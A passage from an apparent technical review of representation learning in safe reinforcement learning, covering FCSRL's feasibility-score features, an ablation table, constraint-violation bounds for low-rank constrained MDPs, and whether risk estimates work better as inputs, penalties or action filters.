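When every cost is 0 or 1, the target for the feasibility score follows the same recursion as a safety critic's. FCSRL therefore trains the encoder to retain the information needed to predict the probability of failure.

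Cen and colleagues argue that the total future cost, the more obvious target, is harder to learn than the feasibility score because it changes more abruptly. If a robot takes ten steps to cross a hazard, with a cost of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 6.5 at the first step and 1 at the last, while the feasibility score is 1 throughout. The paper's proof that the score is smoother relies on absolute changes, so part of the advantage comes from the score's smaller scale. In the corridor, where a fall ends the episode, the two targets are identical.

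In tests on nine robot tasks, three of them with camera images, FCSRL outperformed other ways of learning features on most tasks. Its advantage over predicting total cost was largest where the cost limit was hardest to meet. Parts of the method were then removed in tests on two tasks with a cost limit of 10.

| Version | Goals: return | Goals: cost | Buttons: return | Buttons: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
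| Full method | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 10.0 | 10.7 ± 2.3 | 9.8 |
| Without predicting the next features | 10.3 ± 2.9 | 9.4 | 10.5 ± 2.6 | 9.6 |
| Without predicting feasibility | 7.1 ± 2.7 | 9.8 | 9.0 ± 2.9 | 10.2 |
| Features only, without the original state | 5.9 ± 3.3 | 9.7 | 7.3 ± 4.3 | 9.6 |

Predicting feasibility raised the return considerably on the goal task and less clearly on the button task. The average cost stayed close to the limit in every version, so better features made the agent more capable at the same level of safety. The last row shows that features trained to predict danger can lose information that the agent needs for its task, such as the distance to the goal.

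In *Q-Supervised Contrastive Representation*, Yang, Xu and Zhang (2025) separate the information relevant to reward from that relevant to cost. Their agent learns only from recorded data, which may include a particular route and a particular hazard but never the two together. Separate features should help it handle the new combination. The paper reports that the method also generalises better to unseen environments.

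### What theory says about learned features

None of these experiments guarantees that an agent with learned features will meet its cost limit. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, prove such a result for a restricted class of problems, in which a short list of features φ determines every transition probability:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′)

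Here μ(s′) is a second list of the same length, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The agent doesn't know either list in advance. These features describe how the environment changes, so they don't express danger directly, but the agent uses them to estimate both future reward and future safety. An error in the features can therefore make a policy look both more rewarding and safer than it is.

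The agent occasionally has to try random actions to learn the features, so Zhou and colleagues distinguish between the policy the algorithm recommends and the one it follows while exploring. Over K rounds of learning, the total violation grows in proportion to √K for the recommended policies and K^(3/4) for the policies with exploration, ignoring logarithmic and problem-dependent factors. With 10,000 rounds, these terms are 100 and 1,000, or an average of 0.01 and 0.1 per round. The recommended policy can therefore look much safer than the agent was during training.

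These bounds allow safe rounds to compensate for unsafe ones. If an agent exceeds the limit by 0.1 in half the rounds and stays 0.1 below it in the other half, its total violation is 0. Zhou and colleagues also bound a stricter measure that counts only the violations. With exploration, this bound grows in proportion to K^(7/8), where K is the number of rounds. Ignoring the constant factor, that is about 0.32 per round after 10,000 rounds. They state that none of their results implies safety in every episode during learning. The proofs also assume that the true features are among a finite set of candidates.

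*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) presents a different algorithm for the same type of problem and also obtains a bound that grows with K^(3/4). In this paper, the growth comes from accumulated errors in the learned features.

### Input, penalty or filter?

Sauté RL's pendulum experiments separate the effect of a risk input from that of a penalty. The evidence for the steps-to-cost model is less direct, because Mani and colleagues always added it to algorithms that already had a way of enforcing safety. One of these was CSC, which filters out actions with a high estimated risk. In Safety Gym, CSC kept the cost low but earned little reward, and it learned faster with the risk input. This suggests that a filter and a risk input can work together, but it doesn't show which would work better with the same risk estimate.

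Neither Mani and colleagues nor Keswani and Bhattacharyya tried using the steps-to-cost output as a penalty or a filter. A penalty would be easy to build, for example by subtracting a multiple of the probability of an accident within the safety horizon from the reward. A filter would be harder because the model estimates the danger of states, not actions, so the agent would also need to predict which state each action leads to.

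Both studies also lack a comparison that would show whether the information about danger causes the improvement. The steps-to-cost model adds a neural network and gives the policy 10 to 30 more inputs. A network of the same size that predicted something unrelated to safety, such as the robot's future speed, might also make learning easier.
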